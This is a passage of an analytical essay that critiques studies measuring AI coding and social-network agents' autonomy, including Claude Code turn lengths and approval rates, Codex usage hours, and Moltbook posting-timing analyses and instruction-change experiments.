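Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the rise, because it was smooth and new models would have produced jumps. The researchers infer that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them, and cite tests of how long the tasks that models can complete are. The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because a new model's effect would also look gradual if users switched to it gradually.

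The mix of users and projects also changed. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the later fall came from this growth and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If so, holiday projects may also have contributed to the January peak.

Even with the same users, turn length is a poor measure of independence. Anthropic released a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times faster. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in that mode, with no more human involvement. Splitting work among sub-agents also shortens turns. But an agent that waits half an hour for a slow test has a long turn without deciding anything.

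Researchers at Stanford have since repeated the measurement on public data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. This supports the general picture that most turns are very short and a few are long. The longest turns fluctuated between January and September 2026, so the data don't show that the rise continued. The sample is also unusual because 16% of sessions came from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

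OpenAI's data show how many agents one person runs at once, which turn length does not measure. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the time that each user's agents were active in a day on Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent activity on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Nearly 29% of the employees using Codex had at least five agents running at once at some point that week, whereas about two-thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

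Someone supervising five agents probably watches each one less closely, even if every turn is short. These hours aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's minutes, because Johnston and colleagues include gaps of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses. They remove longer gaps because an agent is often waiting for its user then.

### Approvals and interruptions

Auto-approval is a more direct measure of latitude, since it shows whether a user let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

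Anthropic reads this as trust that builds with experience. Some users may instead be switching off the default approval requests because they dislike them. The pattern could also reflect which users reach high session counts. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and people who had a bad experience with auto-approval may have left.

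Experience also doesn't lead people to delegate more in every product. In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used the Claude.ai chatbot for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work through it with Claude.

The meaning of auto-approval is also changing. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), several coding agents now have an automatic mode in which a separate checker, usually another language model, allows or blocks each action. Actions in this mode are still checked, although no human approves them.

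Interruptions in Claude Code increased with experience too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and a later survey of developers gives it some support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of respondents reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, most often because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

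The rise has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and longer turns give them more time to interrupt. The study can't rule this out because it counts interruptions per turn, not per minute.

Many corrections also come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but objected to its finished work (by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure) after roughly 46% of prompts. The second figure is approximate because a small language model labelled the prompts, and its labels matched human judgements of whether a prompt was an objection only 79% of the time. Even so, interruptions are clearly only a small part of human oversight.

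A low interruption rate may mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. Anthropic reports that interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The better results make it less likely that interventions fell because staff were paying less attention, but the models, the tasks and the staff's habits could all have changed over those months.

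A randomised comparison avoids much of this problem. *Wink* (2026) describes a live test of a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and redirects it automatically. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the system was on. Since both groups worked during the same period, the system is a much more likely cause than a change in how closely people watched the agent.

### When the agent stops to ask

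Claude can also reduce its own independence by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation before acting. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

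Anthropic takes Claude's questions as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, or because of product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting.

Baumann and colleagues got a different result. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which was less often than users interrupted and, as they note, far below Anthropic's figure. The difference may come from the users or from how stops were counted. Their example of a stop involves a tool that Claude Code uses to ask the user questions. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Until somebody applies one definition to both datasets, it is unclear whether the agent or the user stops the work more often.

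### Scores that a model assigns

For the API sample, Anthropic had no record of approvals or interruptions, so it had Claude read each tool call in context and judge whether a person was involved. Claude judged that there was some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, and 73% across all tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who delegate more, may bring the harder tasks.

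These percentages are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words even if that person isn't directing the agent, for example when an agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore calls the estimates an upper bound. But the estimates could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

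Tests of AI models could also have produced some of the gap between simple and complex tasks. One of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, autonomously finding unknown security flaws, is a common subject for such tests, and people running them often leave the model alone on purpose. The classifications don't separate tests from real use. If tests are more common among complex tasks, the lower figure may be a poor measure of how customers supervise difficult work.

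Claude also scored the same calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores if the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions and high scores if it appeared to be operating independently. It gave each call a risk score as well (how much harm an error could cause), and Anthropic averaged both scores over groups of similar calls.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
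| Checking a system's health on a heartbeat | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for a user | 3.2 | 4.4 |

A heartbeat check gets a higher autonomy score than deploying a bug fix, although the fix almost certainly involves more choices. The owner has usually decided in advance what to check and how often, so the check's score should be low under the "explicit instructions" half of the definition. The high score makes sense only if Claude gave more weight to nobody being there. Meeting reminders fit the same explanation. An agent could therefore score 8 without having chosen a goal, and a high average across a platform wouldn't be evidence that its agents had goals of their own.

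The model that grades the transcripts is from the same family as the agents, so if Claude misreads a situation while acting in it, it may misread the transcript in the same way. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting customers' records. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, and they believe that many of the highest-risk actions, such as apparent data theft, were security evaluations.

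In Anthropic's Economic Index, Claude rates the autonomy of chat conversations on a separate scale from 1 to 5. According to PPC Land, the average moved from 3.38 to 3.41 between November 2025 and February 2026. A change of 0.03 is hard to interpret because the scale's steps have no fixed size.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring self-direction by examining who made which decisions. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session, divides them into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and attributes each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

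This is more informative than the length of a turn, since two ten-minute turns can differ completely in who planned the work. But the percentages count all decisions equally, so the user's share can be small even when the user settled everything important. For example, choosing what to build may count as one decision and naming files as twenty.

The same study found that each prompt led to about 10 actions by Claude on average. *TraceLab* (2026), using separate logs from Claude and Codex, found a similar 11 tool calls per request. The number depends heavily on the user. Prompts from people the classifier rated as novices at the task led to about five actions, while prompts from those rated as experts led to about 12. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. An agent may therefore do more on its own because its user described the job better.

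All of this begins with a request from a person. *AgentLogs* (2026) examines how often agents start work without one, using what triggered each session of GitHub's cloud coding agent from May 2025 to September 2026. About 2% of sessions began automatically, after a failed software check or a security or quality alert. Most of the others began with a comment, a prompt or an assigned task, although about 11% came through other software, where a person may or may not have been involved. Much like a heartbeat, an automatic trigger starts a session without a person acting at that moment, but a person still decided to set it up.

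Agents that run with nobody present are the hardest to find in these datasets. Anthropic's measurements of turns and decisions cover only interactive sessions, and the company says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues exclude batch scripts from their hours, and Baumann and colleagues filter out sessions that appear to come from bots. The API sample does include agents on heartbeats, but only as isolated calls, so it can't show what one agent did over a day.

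## Using the timing of posts to separate agents from their owners

Outside researchers have no usage logs for Moltbook's agents, but they can see when each public post appeared. In February 2026, Ning Li of Tsinghua University used those times to estimate which agents ran on their own and which had a person prompting them. The method relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post right away disrupts that pattern.

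### The coefficient of variation

Li measures the rhythm with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the mean gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Dividing σ by μ puts an agent that posts hourly and one that posts daily on the same scale.

Suppose an agent's gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours, and the squared distances from it are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.63 hours, and dividing it by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.16. Another agent has gaps of 1, 1, 12, 1 and 5 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but the squared distances average 18.4, so the standard deviation is about 4.29 hours and the CoV about 1.07.

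An agent that posts at random, with the same chance of posting at every moment, has a CoV of 1 in the long run. A much lower score suggests the agent posts on a schedule, and a higher one means posts come in bursts separated by long silences. Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and leaves those in between undecided.

The data consist of 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents, from the launch to 10 February. Li calculated the CoV from posts alone, because agents often comment in reaction to something, and only for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The CoV was below 0.5 for 15.3% of these accounts, between 0.5 and 1.0 for 29.9%, and above 1.0 for 54.8%. The median was 1.08, close to what random timing would give.

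These percentages leave out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. Accounts above 1.0 are a majority of those Li could score, but only 9.6% of all accounts in the data, and accounts below 0.5 are 2.7% of the total. 10a Labs cite the study as estimating that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence, but that majority is only of the accounts Li could score.

### What an unattended agent would score

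A heartbeat wakes an agent regularly, but by Li's own description the agent reads the site at each waking and then decides whether to write anything. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has the same probability p of posting each time. The gaps between its posts will be multiples of four hours, and their CoV will be √(1 − p) in the long run. If the agent posts at half of its wakings, it scores about 0.71 and counts as undecided. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them.

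This means an agent looks less autonomous the more often it decides it has nothing to add. Under any conception of autonomy that gives weight to an agent's own judgement, those decisions should make it look more autonomous.

Skipped wakings can't push the long-run score above 1, but several other things can, without anyone prompting the agent. For example, Moltbook's suggested interval changed from about four hours to 30 minutes in the middle of the study. An agent that followed both intervals and posted at every waking, with ten four-hour gaps and then forty half-hour gaps, would score 1.17. Many OpenClaw agents also run on home computers, and an agent that posts hourly from a machine that is on for eight hours and then off for sixteen each day would score about 1.8.

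*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such daily windows. It examined the 20 most active agents that had lasted at least a day in the site's first twelve days. All 20 were significantly more active at some hours than at others, and several did most of their posting and commenting within two to six hours of the day. The researchers think this is consistent with different schedules, configurations or locations.

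Agents can also react to events. Li describes a mechanism, separate from the heartbeat, that lets an agent respond immediately when another user mentions it. Leaving out comments removes most of these reactions. But an owner can set an agent to post whenever a price moves or a news story appears, and those posts would come in bursts with no person present.

Small samples cause the opposite error. An account with five posts has only four gaps, and four random gaps can easily look regular. An agent that posts five times at random moments has about a 20% chance of scoring below 0.5, or 13% if the software divides by three instead of four when it calculates the standard deviation. Li doesn't report how many posts the scored accounts had, but in the smaller dataset of Price and colleagues, 431 of the 579 accounts with more than five posts had ten or fewer. Some of the accounts that Li calls autonomous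 therefore probably got that label by chance.

### Irregular machines

The study closest to a replication reached the opposite interpretation. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CoV for the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of the forty-day dataset, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine scored above 0.7, which the researchers classed as irregular, but they concluded that these accounts were automated because the median gaps were under four minutes and often under one. One account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

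A script that sends a batch of messages and then waits has a high CoV, and so does a person who posts in spare moments, so a score above 1 isn't enough to identify a person. The result doesn't show that Li's irregular posters were scripts, because these were the busiest accounts and comments come in bursts more readily than posts.

Li's data contain a similar case among posts, in which 118 had identical text, "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", and every one came from an account with a CoV above 2. A person presumably started that campaign, but probably no one prompted an agent separately for each copy.

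### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li acknowledges that irregular posting may have causes other than human prompting, and relies mainly on Moltbook's shutdown to rule them out. After the security breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key. This was a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that might affect two groups differently. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first.

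The main problem is that the shutdown makes timing irregular. According to the Methods section, Li removed only gaps shorter than one second, so an account that posted both before and after the shutdown kept a gap of about two days. Suppose a perfectly regular agent has nineteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 48. Its mean gap is 6.2 hours, its standard deviation is about 9.6 hours, and its CoV is about 1.5, so Li would class it as human-influenced. The agent would need about 96 regular gaps, or sixteen days of posting, to bring its CoV below 1.0, but the data cover only fourteen days. The shutdown would affect the scores of slower agents less. Ten daily gaps and one of two days give a CoV of only 0.26.

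An account that posted before the outage and returned within six hours of the restart therefore had a good chance of scoring above 1.0, whatever triggered its posts. The overall figure includes many accounts that posted only before or only after the outage, and their scores don't include the gap. Even if every agent had been running on a timer, the first to return would probably have looked more irregular than the rest.

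The outage may also explain another result that Li offers as support. Calculated separately for three periods, the share of accounts with regular timing was 9.2% for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February. Li attributes the jump to heartbeat agents resuming before people did. But the low figure comes from the period that contained the outage, and a long gap in a short record would lower the share in any case.

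The comparison figure of 36.9% appears to be out of date. In the first version of Li's paper, dated 7 February, the threshold was three posts and 36.8% of scored accounts were irregular. The 12 February version raised the threshold to five posts, and the irregular share rose to 54.8%, but the paper kept the old comparison with the same test statistic. The figure of 87.7% is still high compared with 54.8%, but much less striking.

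Li's dates also don't match a 44-hour outage. The paper puts the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 UTC on 3 February, about 68 hours later. The site probably came back at 13:25 on 2 February, almost exactly 44 hours after the shutdown. Price and colleagues recorded no comments on 1 February but 41,518 on 2 February, and Li's data also contain comments from 2 February. If Li's analysis used the restart time given in the Methods, its "first six hours" began a full day after the site reopened, and the accounts in that window were not necessarily the first to return.

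Even with the right dates, it's unclear what the order in which agents returned should show. Li gives two conflicting accounts. In one, regular agents came back later because their owners had to notice the outage and reconnect them. In the other, heartbeat agents came back before people did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. If the site reset every key, as Li reports, only the first account can be right, and the order of return depends on how soon each owner noticed. Owners who often prompted their agents would probably have noticed quickly, as would owners who never prompted their agents but enjoyed reading what they wrote.

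A better test would score each account on its posts from before the shutdown and then check which accounts returned first. But few accounts had posted enough by then to be scored. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) counts 13,875 posts and 6,159 active agents up to the morning of 31 January, or just over two posts per agent.

### Other checks on the method

If a high CoV indicates a human operator, it should correlate with other signs of one. In the first version of the paper it did, though weakly. Li found that accounts on X with no followers owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. Irregular agents also scored higher on a measure of promotional and task-related language. Li took this agreement as validation of the CoV.

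In the second version, with more data and a stricter threshold, both associations disappeared. Li now argues that timing, content and ownership capture separate dimensions of human involvement. This could be true, since an owner can prompt an agent to write about anything at any hour. But if agreement between the measures supported the method, the lack of agreement should count at least slightly against it. A weaker content measure may partly explain the result, because Li says that scoring by a language model was unavailable for the larger dataset. But Li also says in the Methods section that such a model scored every post, so it is unclear which measure the comparison used. Li collected, analysed and wrote up the data in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

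The paper has no ground truth, which would be a set of posts of known origin, and Moltbook can't supply one. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, a 2026 study of 61 days of Moltbook data, concludes that nobody can tell from the data whether an agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

Researchers can create ground truth by running their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did this for a different purpose, with agents scheduled to wake every 20 minutes for a week. That schedule would have given 504 sessions per agent, but each had only about 400. When server limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. People therefore affected the agents' timing, even though the agents had fixed instructions and nobody told them what to write at each session. Scoring the posts of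 such agents, with and without deliberate prompts from an owner, would directly test the CoV.

### Where the viral themes came from

Li used the scores to investigate six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, looked up the CoV of the account that posted it, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. Li classified a theme as probably human-seeded if the first poster's CoV was above 1.0 or if the theme's share of content fell by more than half, unless the theme matched a suggestion in the platform's instructions.

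| Theme | First match (UTC) | First poster's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, the lobster religion | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Undecided (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
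| "My human" | Not given | Not scored | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not given | Not scored | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The paper emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could score only four of the six first posters. Only 15.3% of all scored accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous account about 51% of the time. The four first posters were also all active before the shutdown, so if they kept posting afterwards, their scores include the shutdown period.

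The earliest use of a keyword may have little to do with how a theme spread. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* counts one post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th and about 400 on the 29th, so the first post to match the keywords for consciousness was among the site's first 45. That post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and those for hostility to humans included "humans are", which can also begin neutral or friendly sentences about people. Later posters may never have seen the first match, and language models trained on science fiction could easily have arrived at the same themes separately.

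The falls in share are also hard to interpret. "My human" fell more than three of the four themes that Li calls human-seeded, but Li attributes its fall to a disruption to the platform's suggestions and the others to the absence of people. The site's mix of topics was also changing. Price and colleagues found that religious language in posts fell from 14.3% on 29 January to 3.5% on 8 February, while cryptocurrency language rose from 3.6% to a peak of 16.3% on 6 February. Li reports that cryptocurrency content fell after the restart. The two studies used different keywords, and the trend seems to depend on that choice.

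There is better evidence of human involvement in particular posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose findings Li cites, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Platformer reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was quoting fake screenshots when he called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent." Tracing screenshots requires no assumption about heartbeats, but it doesn't show whether humans were involved in the thousands of other posts on the same themes.

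A few accounts can also make a theme look more widespread than it is. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) studied posts from April and May in which agents made claims on behalf of AI agents as a group, for example about their rights or the threats they face. Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the sample made any strong claim of this kind, and two accounts produced 44% of the claims. People prompting these accounts could explain this concentration, but Cha and Kim point out that the instructions or training of a few very active agents could produce the same pattern.

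### The comment farm

Timing worked better for detecting coordination between accounts. Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, made 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments collected for roughly the first ten days. The comments known to be theirs are only about 3.4% of the 3.86 million that Li counted from agents over the fourteen days.

Of the farm's dated comments, 99.8% appeared on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. (The sub-second timing in the paper's abstract seems to refer to successive comments from a single account.) The accounts mostly chose posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Their comments came about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other comments, which would have put them near the top of new discussions.

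Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script that worked through a list of posts. Short gaps alone would be weak evidence, because separate scripts watching the same feed of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. Separate scripts are a poorer explanation for why all four accounts became extremely active on the same day and then nearly stopped. But the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits is evidence against a single operator, unless that person used many different prompts.

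The farm's share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after 5 February, and Li attributes the drop in the abstract to an intervention by the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook's instruction files had included a limit of 100 comments a day since 31 January, so the site evidently wasn't enforcing the limit when the farm was active.

The CoV would not have detected this operation. Li calculates it from posts, so an account that only comments gets no score. Price and colleagues found that 32.4% of active accounts only commented. In Li's data, 39% of comments also had no author name, which Li suspects was due to automated commenting by the platform or deliberate concealment. Price and colleagues found the same problem in about 2% of their comments and attributed it to deleted accounts or inconsistencies in how the site returned its data.

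### What regular timing shows about autonomy

If, despite these problems, an account does post every four hours for two weeks, including at night, that is good evidence of human absence, since a person is very unlikely to have typed a prompt each time. It is also modest evidence of self-sufficiency, since the agent ran without a failure long enough to disturb its schedule.

Regular timing isn't evidence that an agent chose its own goals. An owner can schedule the instruction "advertise my token" as easily as an open invitation to look around, and a script with no language model can post more regularly than an agent given either prompt. In Li's data, accounts with regular timing wrote 64% of a group of posts about minting a token called CLAW. Li describes these as technical discussions, but Price and colleagues describe posts of this type as formulaic commands. 10a Labs use the term "delegated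 agency" for automated systems carrying out instructions that people wrote, and the term applies equally well to agents with a CoV of 0.1 and agents with a CoV of 2.

Relational accounts allow an agent to be autonomous while depending on others, which further complicates the use of timing. An agent that waits for an interesting argument and responds to it engages with others more than one that posts on the hour, but its timing will be less regular. A low CoV is therefore best understood as evidence of scheduled automation, which is only one part of what most people mean by autonomy.

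*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a later paper on attribution, tries to identify only which product is visiting a website, but it uses network traffic and browser behaviour as well as the timing of requests. Across repeated trials, Claude's requests were fast and consistent, Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced, and ChatGPT's had the most variable gaps. Timing therefore depends partly on the software, even when researchers control the task.

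Moltbook could use signals like these to detect posts that don't come from an agent's usual software, such as those an owner sends directly with the agent's key. The signals would not help detect posts that an owner told the agent to write, because those would also come from the usual software.

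## Testing how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its instructions

Posting times reveal little about what an owner told an agent to do. Researchers who run their own agents know exactly what instructions the agents have, and can change them. If they change one part of an agent's set-up, such as a configuration file, and keep the rest the same, any change in behaviour beyond what chance would produce must come from that part. To estimate how much behaviour varies by chance, they need to run several agents with each set-up, because a language model's output varies from run to run and agents on a live site read different posts.

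### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, published in May 2026, reports an experiment in which 13 OpenClaw agents ran on Moltbook for a week. The control agent used default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it in their personality file (SOUL.md), four in their language model and four in their operating rules (AGENTS.md). All 13 ran at the same time, so changes on the site should have affected them all.

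The researchers measured the length of posts and comments, the number of question marks and disagreement phrases ("I disagree", "However", "But") per sentence, and how many submolts each agent wrote in.

| Agent | What differed | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: cryptic, speaks rarely | 9.3 | 0% | 3.2% | 5 |
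| Explainer | Personality: warm and thorough | 261.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality: challenges consensus | 122.1 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality: adopts others' tone | 84.3 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
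| Maverick | Rules: full autonomy, memory | 89.0 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: full autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: limited autonomy, memory | 84.5 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: limited autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

Personality files had the largest effect, with a 28-fold difference in length of writing between Oracle and Explainer. But the files had asked for these styles almost word for word. Oracle's included "Never ask questions" and "One precise sentence beats a paragraph". The result shows that a model can follow written style rules for a week on a noisy site, but it doesn't show that a personality file changes anything it doesn't mention.

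Other experiments suggest caution about that. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), an instruction to be agreeable made models describe themselves as more agreeable, but personas didn't consistently change the models' sycophancy or risk-taking. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found that personas changed models' self-descriptions without a matching change in behaviour. Writing is most of what an agent does on Moltbook, so style is a kind of behaviour there, but it may be a poor guide to what Contrarian would do with its owner's email.

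The Sonnet and GPT agents wrote in only one submolt, while the control wrote in eight. The researchers conclude that the control's wider range came from its default instructions and not its model, but the Sonnet and GPT agents had the same default files, so the files can't explain the difference. It could come from the model or from the prompt that woke the agents, which told the control to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" and the other two to engage "with the platform".

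### Telling an agent that it is autonomous

A rule gave Maverick and Drifter "FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook". Other rules encouraged them to post freely, trust their own judgement and not wait for human input, since it was "better to engage than stay silent". Sentinel and Ghost had "LIMITED autonomy". Their rules were to check whether each post was necessary, accurate and safe, and not to act when in doubt.

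No person approved posts in either group, so all four agents had the same freedom. The rules differed mainly in how much they encouraged posting, and an agent could have followed the "full autonomy" rules perfectly just by posting a lot.

It isn't clear that the rules had that effect, because the study reports no counts of posts or comments. All 13 agents also shared a heartbeat checklist that required them, in every session, to answer replies, find three interesting posts and comment. Only writing a new post was optional. The checklist probably fixed much of their activity, and it conflicted with the cautious agents' rule to stay out when unsure.

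The measures the study does report give little sign that the two "full autonomy" agents were more self-directed. They wrote in an average of 6.5 submolts, compared with 7.5 for the two cautious agents, and their posts and comments were slightly shorter. Maverick asked far more questions than the others, which the researchers attribute to its combination of autonomy and memory. They suggest that Ghost explored widely because it had no memory and so formed no habits, but Drifter also had no memory and wrote in only five submolts. The study had only one agent per condition and no significance tests, so these differences could be due to chance. OpenClaw also kept a running session for each agent, so the agents without memory files may still have had earlier exchanges in their context.

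A better test would look for behaviour that the instructions didn't call for, such as returning to the same unprompted project over many sessions. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) came closer to this by removing the task. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, with a memory store and a way to message the operator. The prompt told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

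GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 worked out an ant-colony algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and then looked for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature in all three of its runs, while Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time.

Nothing in the prompt implied ant colonies, so this is some evidence that an agent can choose a specific goal for itself, although the prompt did require it to find something to explore. Szeider also used settings that make a model's output less random, which would make three runs of the same model more alike.

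### When Moltbook changed its own files

Moltbook's agents fetch their checklist from the site, so a single edit can reach most of them within hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues treated six edits to the platform's instruction files as natural experiments. For most of the edits, they compared the week before with the week after.

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
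| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of about every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
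| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behaviour overnight, while agents ignore general guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. They call posting volume, response speed, spam and votes "instruction-driven" because these shifted after edits to the instructions. They call the features that persisted through all six edits "model-driven": most agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, the vocabulary was much the same in every community, and the tone stayed agreeable.

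The edits applied to everyone, so there was no comparison group, and several of the effects look much smaller after accounting for other changes on the site. Cryptocurrency posts in "general" fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that all other posts in "general" fell by about 79%, although the ban didn't apply to them. Most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts was therefore probably part of a wider decline in posting.

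The limits on new agents, three posts and 20 comments in the first 24 hours, have a similar problem. Average first-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the limit. If "actions" means posts and comments, as it does elsewhere in the paper, first-day comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit. But comments fell across the whole site that week, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day to under 10,000, so the rule may have contributed little to the drop.

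The March drop in posting followed a surge in late February, and posting stayed above its pre-surge level. The new checklist also made answering replies the first priority, yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. These figures cover only four days after the change, but they give only weak support to the idea that agents do whatever the checklist contains.

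A rule tests whether an agent follows instructions only if the agent could have broken it. If a server rejects an agent's 21st comment, the agent comments less whether or not the model read the rule.

The broader claim that an instruction's position matters is still plausible, and *SkillJuror* (2026) supports it with a controlled experiment. Reorganising skill files so that agents could return to supporting material as they worked raised the share of trials in which skill use was spread across the task from 20.7% to 48.4%. Advice in a file that an agent opens only once may have little effect because it's no longer in front of the model when it would apply.

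### What stayed the same

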